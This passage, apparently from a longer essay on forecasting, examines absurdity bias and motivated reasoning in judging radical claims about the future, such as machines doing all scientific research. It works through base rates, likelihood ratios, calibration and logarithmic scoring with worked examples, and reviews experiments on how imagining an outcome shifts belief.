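# Absurdity bias and motivated reasoning in judging radical claims about the future

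## The two errors and how a judgement about the future can be checked

Absurdity bias and motivated reasoning are two errors people make in judging claims about the future. Absurdity bias is rejecting a claim because it sounds strange when strangeness is a poor guide to its truth, or when better evidence should settle the matter. Motivated reasoning is gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Both errors occur in arguments over radical claims, which are claims that the future will differ from the present in a way most people now find hard to picture. Many of these claims concern a transformative technology, one that changes society about as much as agriculture or industry did.

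Four people hear the claim that within twenty years machines will do all scientific research. A lawyer laughs because it sounds like the plot of a film. A forty-year-old chemist rejects it too. If it were true, she would lose the second half of her career, and she finds herself going through every failure of laboratory automation she can remember. A man with a slow, incurable nerve disease believes it because such machines might find a cure in time for him. An engineer who builds them also believes it, because it would make his job about the most important there is. The chemist has some evidence, though she looked only for evidence against the claim. The other three have so far relied only on their sense of what is normal or on their hopes.

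### Strangeness as a rule of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a slow calculation with a quick judgement. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. The rule has some merit, since distant things look blurrier than near ones within any one scene, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in judgements of probability. When people judge whether something belongs to a category, they tend to go by resemblance, which Tversky and Kahneman called the representativeness heuristic. Told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, people take him for a librarian and overlook that there are many more farmers than librarians.

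The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that a claim is improbable if it violates what is typical or familiar. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He described it as the mirror image of representativeness, in that people think an outcome less likely the less it resembles what a process usually produces. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. Someone using the heuristic would judge all four improbable, although thermodynamics all but rules out an egg unscrambling itself and no known law of physics rules out a thinking machine.

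Absurdity bias is the error of applying the absurdity heuristic where it does not work or where better evidence should override it. Someone who deletes an email from a stranger offering a fortune is using the heuristic well. But someone who knows the densities of helium and air, and still cannot believe that a helium balloon will rise, is showing the bias, because they trust the heuristic over a calculation. Yudkowsky's 2007 argument depends on whether forecasts of the far future are more like the email or more like the balloon.

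### Wanting a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that later researchers treat as the starting point of the modern field, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Psychologists now mostly use "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates, and the term has that meaning in the chapters that follow. A person can have both goals at once, as the chemist may sincerely want to know what machines will be able to do and also badly want the answer to be "not much".

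Kunda's central claim is that people cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence to support it. Their bias affects how they search for that evidence. A student who wants to think that she will do well recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and she may devise a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion, and the whole process feels objective to her.

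If Kunda is right, distant forecasts should be especially vulnerable to motivated reasoning. The evidence about the next twenty years of machine research is thin and mixed, so the chemist and the engineer can each make a respectable case without inventing anything. Intelligence and training don't obviously protect them either. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan cites research in which motives shaped slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, sometimes among expert scientists. He also warns against seeing the error only in people who disagree with you.

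Wishful thinking, also called desirability bias, is judging an outcome more probable because one desires it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, distinguished it from motivated reasoning, which is the broader idea, and from overoptimism, which may have causes other than desire. They judged the evidence for it limited and raised the possibility that desire sometimes makes people more pessimistic. The man with the nerve disease is a clear case of wishful thinking, and so is the chemist, who desires that the thing not happen. The engineer is harder to place. He may care less about the outcome than about being a person whose work matters, and that motive can also lead people to expect dreadful outcomes. A woman who has spent ten years preparing for a catastrophe has a reason to go on thinking it likely, though nobody would say that she desires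 it, so hers would be motivated reasoning without wishful thinking.

Researchers still disagree about when motivated reasoning is an error. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two standards. Under the first, a person who formed her opinions for good reasons may reasonably expect arguments against them to contain mistakes, and may look harder for those mistakes. Under the second, she should assess evidence in the same way whether or not she likes what it implies. The first standard is only as reliable as the opinions she started with, and she may have chosen her sources to suit her preferences. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which one they should follow.

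Either error can also produce a true belief by luck. *Thinking About the Future*, a popular article on forecasting by Anissimov and Mijic, mentions the prediction that family cars would fly by 1960 as typical of a bad genre. Anyone who laughed at that prediction was right, even if they hadn't thought about it. If machines do take over research within twenty years, the man with the nerve disease will also have been right, though his hope will have had nothing to do with the outcome. Explaining why somebody believes a claim therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true, but people are tempted to treat the explanation as if it did. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2007), observed that each side in a controversy needs a theory of the other side's bias, because otherwise onlookers would wonder why reasonable people disagree, and that such theories get too little scrutiny.

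### Where the terms come from

Francis Bacon described something close to motivated reasoning in 1620, in a passage that Hutmacher and colleagues quote at the start of their review. He wrote that once a mind has settled on an opinion, either because the opinion is accepted or because it pleases, it draws everything else in to agree. Psychologists later argued over these two causes. According to Kunda, early researchers assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics replied that every experiment on the subject could also be explained by people drawing flattering conclusions simply because those fitted what they already believed. Kunda tried in her review to move beyond this dispute by describing how a motive could act through ordinary memory and inference. Hutmacher and colleagues report that the basic effect has since been found repeatedly across topics and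 methods, though how to distinguish the influence of wishes from that of prior beliefs is still an open problem.

Absurdity bias has a shorter and less academic history. It is modelled on the rules of thumb that Tversky and Kahneman studied in the 1970s, which are useful but fail in predictable ways. Yudkowsky (2006) applied that research to large-scale disasters in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. The name came a year later, during a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Stranger Than History*, posted on 1 September 2007, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine themselves in 1901, choosing between some outlandish false statements and some true ones about the coming century. Hanson, in *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, asked whether people over- or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. Yudkowsky published his post on absurdity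 on 5 September and looked for causes two days later in *Why Is the Future So Absurd?*.

The post of 5 September contained examples and an argument but no experiments, and Yudkowsky introduced the heuristic with an "if". As the term spread, it also came to imply that the dismissal was wrong. Anissimov and Mijic, who applied it to people who dismiss the idea of a technological singularity (a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than humans), defined it as rejecting an idea for its silliness "even though the evidence supports it". Under that definition, anyone who uses the label in a live dispute must assume that the evidence supports the idea, which is the point in dispute.

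### Putting numbers on a belief

A probability given to a claim about the future can be scored by degrees of accuracy, while laughing at the claim or hoping it is true cannot. The scoring relies on a few terms from statistics.

A base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out true. For example, if 10 of 100 earlier forecasts that machines would take over some profession had come true on time, the base rate would be 10 per cent. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. Someone who knew only this base rate would sensibly start with a prior of 10 per cent.

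People easily lose sight of this starting point. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which subjects read short character sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no sketch, subjects used these figures correctly and put the chance that an unknown member was an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3. They then read about Dick, a married man of thirty who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Nothing in that sketch favours either profession, so their answers should not have changed, but both sets of subjects moved to 0.5.

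A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems illustrates this. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and the question is whether red is the majority. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Each red ball is twice as likely if red is the majority, and each white ball half as likely, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 8. A second person draws twenty balls and gets twelve red and eight white. By the same arithmetic, the ratio is 2 to the power of 12 − 8, or 16. The second sample is therefore twice as strong as evidence, but most people feel that the first is stronger because four out of five looks more lopsided than twelve out of twenty.

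Prior and likelihood ratio combine by multiplication, once the prior is in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A prior of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 changes those odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and it is in this sense that a wish is no evidence. The man with the nerve disease would want a cure just as much if none were coming, so his wanting it has a ratio of 1. The engineer's enthusiasm may help to bring the machines about, and to that extent it is evidence, though one engineer's share in the outcome is small. The likelihood ratio of strangeness depends on how often true claims of the same kind sound strange compared with false ones.

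Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends it as a check on one's own sense of the absurd. If things that a person gives a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing claims too early. If near-certainties come true only half the time, the person is an enthusiast who accepts claims too readily. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A forecaster who answered "10 per cent" to all hundred invented forecasts above would be perfectly calibrated, because ten of them came true, but the answers would not help anyone tell which ten to expect.

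The logarithmic score is a stricter test. It is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supplied a good test case. Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1 per cent chance, and that one in ten such claims comes true. The penalties for ten claims are then as follows.

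| Probability given to each claim | Penalty on the nine that failed | Penalty on the one that came true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 4.61 | 4.70 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.30 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 6.24 | 0.69 | 6.93 |
| 90% | 20.72 | 0.11 | 20.83 |

The scoffer who said 1 per cent was on the right side nine times out of ten but still scored worse than the person who said 10 per cent, because the one miss carried such a heavy penalty. The scoffer scored better than the person who said 50 per cent, but would have scored worse if three claims in twenty had come true instead of two. The enthusiast who gave every claim 90 per cent scored worst by a wide margin.

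### What kinds of evidence there are

We can't yet use any of this to score the claim about machines and science, which concerns one event up to two decades away. But we can already study how strangeness and desire affect people's judgements, and how similar claims have turned out.

Experiments are the best way to find causes. A researcher can randomly assign people to read the same claim in more or less familiar terms, or promise a randomly chosen half of the subjects money if a particular card comes up. Any reliable difference in belief must then come from the strangeness of the wording or from the desire for the money. But the payment is a far smaller stake than a forty-year-old's whole career, so an experiment can show that an error exists without settling how large it is in real disputes.

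The record of old forecasts has the opposite strengths, since the claims were real, the people cared, and the outcomes are known. But it is distorted by selection effects, because the cases people remember or collect are not typical of all cases. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post called the things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened "a highly self-selected sample". A commenter on *Stranger Than History* said that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 were silly. Selection also works in the other direction, since people remember flying cars, which make a good joke, but forget dull forecasts that failed. Only a list compiled before the outcomes were known, with failures included, gives a usable base rate, and Anissimov and Mijic complain that nobody records or checks most of what futurists say.

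Forecasts about AI from recent years come closer to that ideal, because some forecasters attached probabilities to dated questions that have since resolved. Their calibration and logarithmic scores can be calculated directly. But these forecasts reach only a few years ahead, and many of the questions depend on the same underlying trend. A forecaster who guessed that trend correctly will score well on all of those questions, so fifty questions may amount to far fewer independent tests.

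Surveys can record what people expect, what they hope for and what they stand to gain. They can show that people who hope for a technology are also more confident that it will arrive, but this correlation doesn't establish which came first. A person may expect the technology because she wants it, or she may have started to want it after concluding, on decent evidence, that it was coming.

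## When strangeness is evidence against a claim

The lawyer who laughed at the idea of machines doing all scientific research was treating its strangeness as evidence against it. Strangeness is good evidence only where false claims sound strange much more often than true ones. In some settings they do, and laughing is the right response. For forecasts decades ahead, true and false claims may sound strange about equally often (a likelihood ratio close to 1), in which case the idea's strangeness should barely change the lawyer's estimate of whether it is true.

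### Three ways the rule goes wrong

Yudkowsky modelled the absurdity heuristic on representativeness, but in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* he also speculated that the mind might have a separate absurdity detector that reacts most strongly to bad plans and possible cheats. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but he sets off the detector if he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold if you hand over your wallet. Yudkowsky had noticed that people object unusually fiercely to forecasts of future technology, and he suspected this detector was the cause, though he had no data on it.

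He then described three circumstances that turn the heuristic into a bias. One is knowing the underlying laws but letting appearances override them, like the person who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise and still can't believe it. His historical example was the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913, de Forest's accusers cited as evidence of fraud his claim that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", which they called absurd and deliberately misleading. This case is less clear than the balloon, because nobody in 1913 could show by such a simple calculation that transatlantic speech would arrive, and buyers have reasons unrelated to physics to suspect a man selling shares in a distant prospect.

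Known laws can also show that a strange thing is possible. LessWrong's reference entry *Absurdity Heuristic* notes that people can sometimes work out a minimum for what the future will be capable of. Birds, for instance, were proof long before 1903 that something heavier than air could fly. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so such a proof gives little help in predicting when something will arrive. An enthusiast who argues that a technology is coming soon because no law forbids it still needs evidence about timing.

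The next circumstance is having abstract information, such as statistics, that should outweigh the surface impression. Yudkowsky's example was the claim that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. Someone who rejects sound studies with that result only because it seems obvious that medicine cures people would be showing absurdity bias. He added that people ignore abstract information for many reasons, and that doing so is absurdity bias only when the feeling of absurdity is the cause. A surgeon who rejected the same studies because they threatened her income would be engaging in motivated reasoning instead.

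A commenter on his post suggested that people may simply distrust abstract reasoning, because long arguments are prone to mistakes and overconfidence. That distrust is often sensible. If an argument depends on ten steps, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 60 per cent chance of holding (0.95 to the tenth power). The balloon calculation has one or two steps and should override appearances completely. An argument that machines will do all research by a given year has many more, and a listener who senses that something must be wrong with it may be partly responding to its length.

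Yudkowsky's remaining circumstance is a process whose surface features change over the period in question. "Letters take weeks to cross the ocean" was a reliable rule for centuries and then failed within a lifetime. He held that the surface rules of human life are generally unstable over fifty years, so a forecast isn't shown to be false just because it breaks them. In the balloon and medical examples, somebody is ignoring better evidence. A person judging a fifty-year forecast may have no better evidence, and should then be less sure. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had answered an open question too quickly, since some features of the world last much longer than others and little research has established which. People still eat bread and live in families, and a forecast that they will do neither in fifty years deserves more suspicion than one about how they will send messages.

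Surface rules can also mislead people into expecting too much change. A commenter on *Stranger Than History* listed present-day facts that would once have seemed incredible, including that nobody had been to the Moon since 1972 and that the world still ran largely on fossil fuels. Somebody who had watched the first landing in 1969 might well have found it absurd that the visits would stop within four years, because their sense of what was normal included rapid progress in space.

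### The limit set by physical law

Yudkowsky wrote that none of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century is known to have violated the conservation of energy, a law physicists already knew in 1850. He did not conclude from those events that anything can happen. Someone in 1850 who rejected a perpetual motion machine because it violated that law would have been right, and their reason would not have depended on how familiar the machine seemed.

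A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do violate the law of energy conservation as physicists understood it in the 1850s. Physicists kept the law only by redefining mass as a form of energy, following Einstein's equation E = mc². The objection is correct. A forecast in 1850 that a kilogram of metal would one day give more heat than a thousand tonnes of coal would have described nuclear power accurately, but a good physicist could have cited energy conservation against it.

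Yet the correction to the law was narrow. It did not make perpetual motion possible, and it left the old version almost exactly right for steam engines, muscles and falling water. So Yudkowsky's contrast between surface rules and deep ones survives, though today's deep rules may need similar corrections in conditions nobody has examined yet. The contrast still leaves many disputes unsettled, because most radical claims, including the one about machine research, break no known law. Physics can neither rule them out nor make them likely.

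### Two worked examples

When no law settles whether a claim is true, how much its strangeness counts against it is a statistical question. Suppose that 10 per cent of the stories strangers tell in the street before asking for money are true, and that 1 per cent of the true ones and 50 per cent of the false ones sound absurd. Suppose also that 2 per cent of forecasts about technology several decades ahead come true, and that 50 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones sound absurd when people first hear them. These figures are invented, but they let us follow 10,000 claims of each kind.

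| | Street stories | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 1,000 | 200 |
| True claims that sound absurd | 10 | 100 |
| False claims | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False claims that sound absurd | 4,500 | 8,820 |
| Chance that an absurd-sounding claim is true | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Chance that an ordinary-sounding claim is true | 18% | 9.3% |

For the street story, the likelihood ratio of sounding absurd is 1 ÷ 50, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 450, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Absurdity lowers the odds this much because honest people rarely have absurd reasons for needing a bus fare.

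For the forecast, the ratio is 50 ÷ 90, or 5 to 9, so the prior odds of 1 to 49 become 5 to 441, or about 1.1 per cent. The listener who dismisses the forecast is very probably right, mainly because the prior is low, though he may credit his sense of the absurd. Since 98 out of 100 such forecasts fail anyway, he would have been almost as safe in dismissing it before he knew how it sounded. If the prior had been 10 per cent, as it was for the street story, the absurd-sounding forecast would still have had a chance of nearly 6 per cent. With the actual prior of 2 per cent, the chance would rise only to 2.2 per cent even if every true forecast sounded absurd, so that strangeness counted slightly in a forecast's favour.

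The difference matters once further evidence arrives. To bring the strange street story up to even odds, a listener would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 450, which is 50 times what the story would need without the strangeness. The strange forecast needs a ratio of about 88, not quite double the 49 it would need otherwise. Somebody who demands the same overwhelming proof for a long-range forecast as for a beggar's tale about a little blue man is wrongly giving strangeness the same weight in both settings.

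On these figures, a forecast that sounds ordinary will still fail about nine times in ten, but its 9.3 per cent chance of coming true is more than four times the prior, because so few false forecasts sound ordinary. Most long-range forecasts sound absurd, so a listener learns little from hearing one that does and more from hearing one that sounds ordinary.

The ratio also depends on who is listening. One of the true statements in the thought experiment about 1901 concerned the speed of light as an exact limit on all motion. A commenter pointed out that leading physicists of the day might not have found this crazy. George FitzGerald had proposed in 1889 that moving objects contract, Hendrik Lorentz had independently proposed the same in 1892, and by 1899 Lorentz had equations in which time ran differently for moving bodies. A reply conceded that specialists often foresee the most absurd-seeming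 events, and concluded that "surface absurdity counts for nothing". That is nearly right for a layman listening to physics, but a specialist's sense of the absurd draws on much more than how a claim sounds. If fewer of the true claims in her field sound absurd to her than to a layman, her surprise is stronger evidence against a claim than his.

Something similar applies to the complaint "I can't imagine how that would happen". A commenter at Overcoming Bias described it as an argument from a failed search, which is only as good as the search was thorough. Suppose a person who thinks for a minute about how to build some technology has a 95 per cent chance of missing a route that exists. Her failure to find one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and should barely lower her confidence that the technology is possible. If a team of engineers had only a 20 per cent chance of missing the route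 after a year's work, their failure would have a ratio of 0.2, which is substantial evidence against the technology. The same commenter warned that how easily people imagine something depends on what feeds their imagination, such as television. If a person finds thinking machines easy to picture because she has seen forty films about them, that ease isn't evidence that such machines are possible.

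### Where the low prior comes from

If long-range forecasts depend mostly on the prior, then a sceptic who says "that's too wild" may be expressing a prior. In his 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says this reaction usually means that some simple, relevant way of looking at the claim makes it very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. When a founder says that her company will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the very many start-ups that never became anything like it. When a pundit says that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener thinks of the hundreds of years in which it wasn't. Each comparison supplies a base rate, and the speaker can then try to show what makes this company or this decade different.

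This is a better argument than "absurd" because other people can examine whether the comparison is the right one, and the answer may change the prior enormously. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied several comparisons to his own belief that AI might make this the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

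Karnofsky replied that this century does not look like a random one. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thought a prior of about 1 in 1,000 was defensible, but admitted that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15 per cent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176.

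A different comparison gave much higher numbers. Open Philanthropy had also estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The estimate used only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guess was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. These numbers date from 2021 and deliberately leave out what AI systems can do, so they are starting points and no guide to the odds today. They also concern a slightly different claim from the argument about centuries. Still, two respectable ways of choosing a comparison produced priors that differ by a factor of hundreds or more, and nobody can tell which is better from how absurd the claim feels. Sceptics and enthusiasts can each pick the comparison that suits their view.

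### Worse than saying "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky made a stronger historical claim than any of this requires. He wrote that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done "worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have done better to say "I don't know". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, such as 50 per cent each for yes and no.

The logarithmic score makes the claim testable. Let q be the share of dismissed claims that come true. Somebody who gives every claim 50 per cent pays a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, each time, whatever happens. Somebody who gives every claim 1 per cent pays 4.605 when a claim comes true and 0.010 when it fails. The average penalty is therefore

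4.605 × q + 0.010 × (1 − q)

The two forecasters tie when this equals 0.693. Collecting the terms in q gives 4.595 × q = 0.683, so q = 0.149. The scoffer does worse than the person who says "I don't know" only if more than about 15 per cent of the dismissed claims come true. For a scoffer who gives any other probability p below 50 per cent, the same steps lead to

break-even share = ln(2 × (1 − p)) ÷ ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

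| Probability given to each dismissed claim | Penalty when a claim comes true | Share that must come true before "I don't know" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 26.8% |
| 1% | 4.61 | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 10.0% |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 5.0% |

The break-even share falls slowly as the scoffer grows more confident. Someone who gives each claim one chance in a million can be wrong about one claim in twenty-five and still beat someone who always says 50 per cent. But a scoffer who gives each claim a probability of exactly zero loses if even one comes true, because the penalty is then infinite. If Yudkowsky meant literally that the heuristic "ruled out" what happened, his claim is true but weak, since almost any forecasting method beats one that gives zero probability to something that happens.

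A commenter on his post distinguished two meanings of "absurd". It can mean that a claim seems implausible on its surface, or that the claim has less than, say, one chance in a thousand of being true. The commenter thought that surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, even one about the distant future, but that it could never by itself justify calling the claim absurd in the second sense. The worked example of the forecasts is consistent with both points. Strangeness nearly halved the chance there, from 2 to 1.1 per cent, but most of the drop from 50 per cent came from the prior.

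"I don't know" is also an odd baseline for judging the heuristic. A person in 1900 who gave 50 per cent to each of 200 radical forecasts would have expected about 100 of them to come true, which is an extreme view of the coming century. The 50 per cent figure also cannot apply to many rival forecasts at once. If 100 people each name a different machine as the main means of transport in the year 2000, at most one of them can be right. Spreading probability evenly over their answers gives each 1 per cent, the same figure that was treated as scoffing earlier. Whether the heuristic does worse than maximum entropy therefore depends partly on the wording of the questions.

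The main objection to Yudkowsky's claim is the selection effect in his sample. He started from things that had happened, so he could at best show how many true claims sound absurd, while the 15 per cent threshold concerns how many absurd-sounding claims are true. The two shares can differ widely, as in the invented pool of forecasts, where half the true ones sounded absurd but only 1.1 per cent of the absurd-sounding ones were true. Another commenter on the same post cited Carl Sagan's quip that people laughed at the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown.

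Selective memory can reverse the result. Take 1,000 absurd-sounding forecasts from that pool, of which 11 come true and 989 fail. Suppose that historians remember all 11 successes, because they became part of everyday life, but only one failure in 50, or about 20. Of the 31 remembered forecasts, 35 per cent came true, so a scoffer who gave every forecast a 1 per cent chance seems to have done much worse than someone who gave every forecast 50 per cent. Over all 1,000 forecasts, however, the scoffer's average penalty is about 0.06, against 0.69 for the other person. The scoffer wrongly looks worse whenever people remember every success but fewer than about one failure in sixteen. The historical chapter covers how far the surviving records allow a fairer count.

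Yudkowsky's remark that the future is usually absurd can be true even if nearly every absurd forecast is false. If 200 independent forecasts each have a 1.1 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 90 per cent. A sensible person could bet against each forecast and also bet that at least one will come true. Scoffers mistakenly conclude that the future will look familiar, since each strange forecast will probably fail, while enthusiasts see that something strange is coming and mistakenly assume it will be the thing they have in mind.

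### Does every argument end in "that's absurd"?

In 2022, Scott Alexander raised a different difficulty, with the charge of bias itself. He had mocked Neom on Astral Codex Ten, arguing mainly that it was absurd. The Saudi development project included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and, as he put it, as long as Ireland. A reader objected, and Alexander saw merit in the objection because he takes seriously ideas that many people find absurd, such as the multiverse and the danger from AI.

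Alexander's defence was that he had no alternative. Even if he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that by studying Saudi construction projects and adding up every possible saving. But then he would be assuming that there is no Saudi conspiracy to develop amazing building methods and hide them from the world, and his only ground for that would be that such a conspiracy is absurd. Any argument against the conspiracy would have unargued premises of its own. Alexander wrote that it is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but that someone who questions all of them never finishes. Everyone has to trust an intuitive judgement at some point, so perhaps it is fine to do so at the start.

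The same problem exists in probability theory. Econlib (2005) points out that Bayes' rule tells people how to change their probabilities but not which ones to begin with. A prior may be the result of an earlier update, but the first prior cannot be, and if it was wrong, everything built on it may be wrong too. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held, in effect, that people should begin from common sense. This advice is awkward for radical claims, because common sense grows out of familiar experience, and the dispute is over how far familiar experience can guide us. Evidence can correct a bad starting point as long as the prior is not zero. Two people who start at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 will both be above 99 per cent after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million. But evidence that strong about a forecast for 2050 may not arrive until close to 2050, and until then they will go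 on disagreeing.

Alexander's argument shows that "you are relying on a sense of the absurd" cannot be a criticism on its own, since everybody relies on one. An engineer who expects machines to take over research does so when he says that progress would hardly stop just now or that so many investors can't all be mistaken. But this doesn't mean that every point at which people stop reasoning and rely on that sense is equally good. Alexander thought that a man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans is doing something wrong. The man has stopped before consulting a large body of easily available evidence, and biologists don't claim what he finds absurd.

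A person can compare stopping places by asking how much the answer would change if the assumption failed. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the Saudis can build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, and that Neom would then have an even chance of success. That possibility adds one percentage point to Neom's prospects. If the secret conspiracy has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it adds a twentieth of a point. Each step down changes the answer less, so a person can stop early without much risk. The chemist, however, dismisses machine research because she believes no machine could ever choose a good research question. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she is wrong about that, her conclusion could change a great deal, and she has stopped too soon. These percentages are again intuitive judgements, and the only outside test of them is the person's calibration.

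Alexander was not entirely fair to Yudkowsky on one point. He accepted the three cases as true but thought they covered only rare situations, in which somebody else hands over clear facts "on a silver platter". That describes the balloon and the medical studies well enough, but not the instability of surface rules, because a person thinking alone can notice that a forecast is for fifty years ahead and become less certain without being given any facts. Neom, by contrast, was a construction project that its sponsors proposed to build with present-day engineering and money, so his sense of the absurd drew on far more relevant experience than it would have for a forecast about the buildings of 2100.

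Alexander also distinguished private judgement from public argument. He saw no harm in calling a project silly and moving on in a blog post for readers who already agree. He objected to people who claim to settle a live dispute but only mock the other side. When he was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, and he went looking for rebuttals. He found only mockery, which didn't help him, even though he came to regard the book as pseudoscience. Accusing a sceptic of absurdity bias is just as unhelpful unless the accuser can produce the law, the data or the record of instability that the sceptic has overlooked.

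## Experiments on how people judge strange and unfamiliar claims

Yudkowsky suspected that people object to forecasts of future technology because the forecasts trigger a feeling of absurdity, but he had no data. Nearly twenty years later, nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which would make a future technology sound stranger to some people than to others while keeping the evidence the same. Psychologists have tested related ideas. People believe an outcome more after imagining it, and a statement more after reading it several times. They also think past events were easier to predict than they were. Expert reviewers give unusual research proposals lower scores. Several of these results explain enthusiasts' errors at least as well as sceptics' errors. A common mistake about growth also makes people's forecasts too cautious, without any reaction to strangeness.

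### Imagining an outcome

Some evidence on Hanson's question about easily imagined scenarios predates it by decades. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

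Carroll's football result is a reason for caution in applying this work to forecasts, because imagining changed people's answers about one striking event but not their predictions of the season's record. If that pattern is general, a film about robot scientists might affect answers to "will machines do all research?" more than answers to "what share of experiments will machines run in 2045?".

Carroll explained the effect by the availability heuristic, another of Tversky and Kahneman's rules of thumb, under which people judge an outcome likely if it comes to mind easily. Asking some students to explain the imagined outcome as well made no further difference. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed this and similar experiments and proposed a different mechanism, in which people explain or imagine an outcome by temporarily assuming that it will happen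 and then checking how well it fits what they know. While they assume it, they frame the problem around it, interpret evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. They become more confident in that outcome and less confident in the alternatives because they never assumed the alternatives in the same way.

On Koehler's account, a planner who spends a week working out how society should respond if machines take over research will become more convinced that they will, even if the exercise contained no evidence about whether they will. A critic who spends the week on how the machines might fail will become less convinced. Neither needs to want the outcome. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people imagined either winning a contest or being arrested,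 and both groups came to think the event they had imagined was more likely to happen to them. Wishful thinking could explain this effect for winning a contest, but hardly for being arrested.

Sherman and colleagues then tested what happens when people struggle to imagine something. Their subjects read about a disease whose symptoms were either easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, or vague or internal, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms raised people's estimates of their chance of catching the disease, while struggling to imagine the difficult ones lowered them.

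This is probably the closest experimental support for absurdity bias, because most people find radical claims hard to picture. The support is limited, though, because something can be hard to picture without being absurd, like an inflamed liver, or absurd but easy to picture, like a talking dog. The result also depends on the effort to picture something. If it carries over to technology, asking a sceptic to "just imagine" a world run by machines could make him more sceptical, unless someone helps him picture it.

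### When detail makes a story more believable

Vivid stories make a claim easy to picture, and they can push belief too far. Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because A happens whenever A and B both happen, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the error of judging A and B together more probable than A alone, and they found it among professional forecasters.

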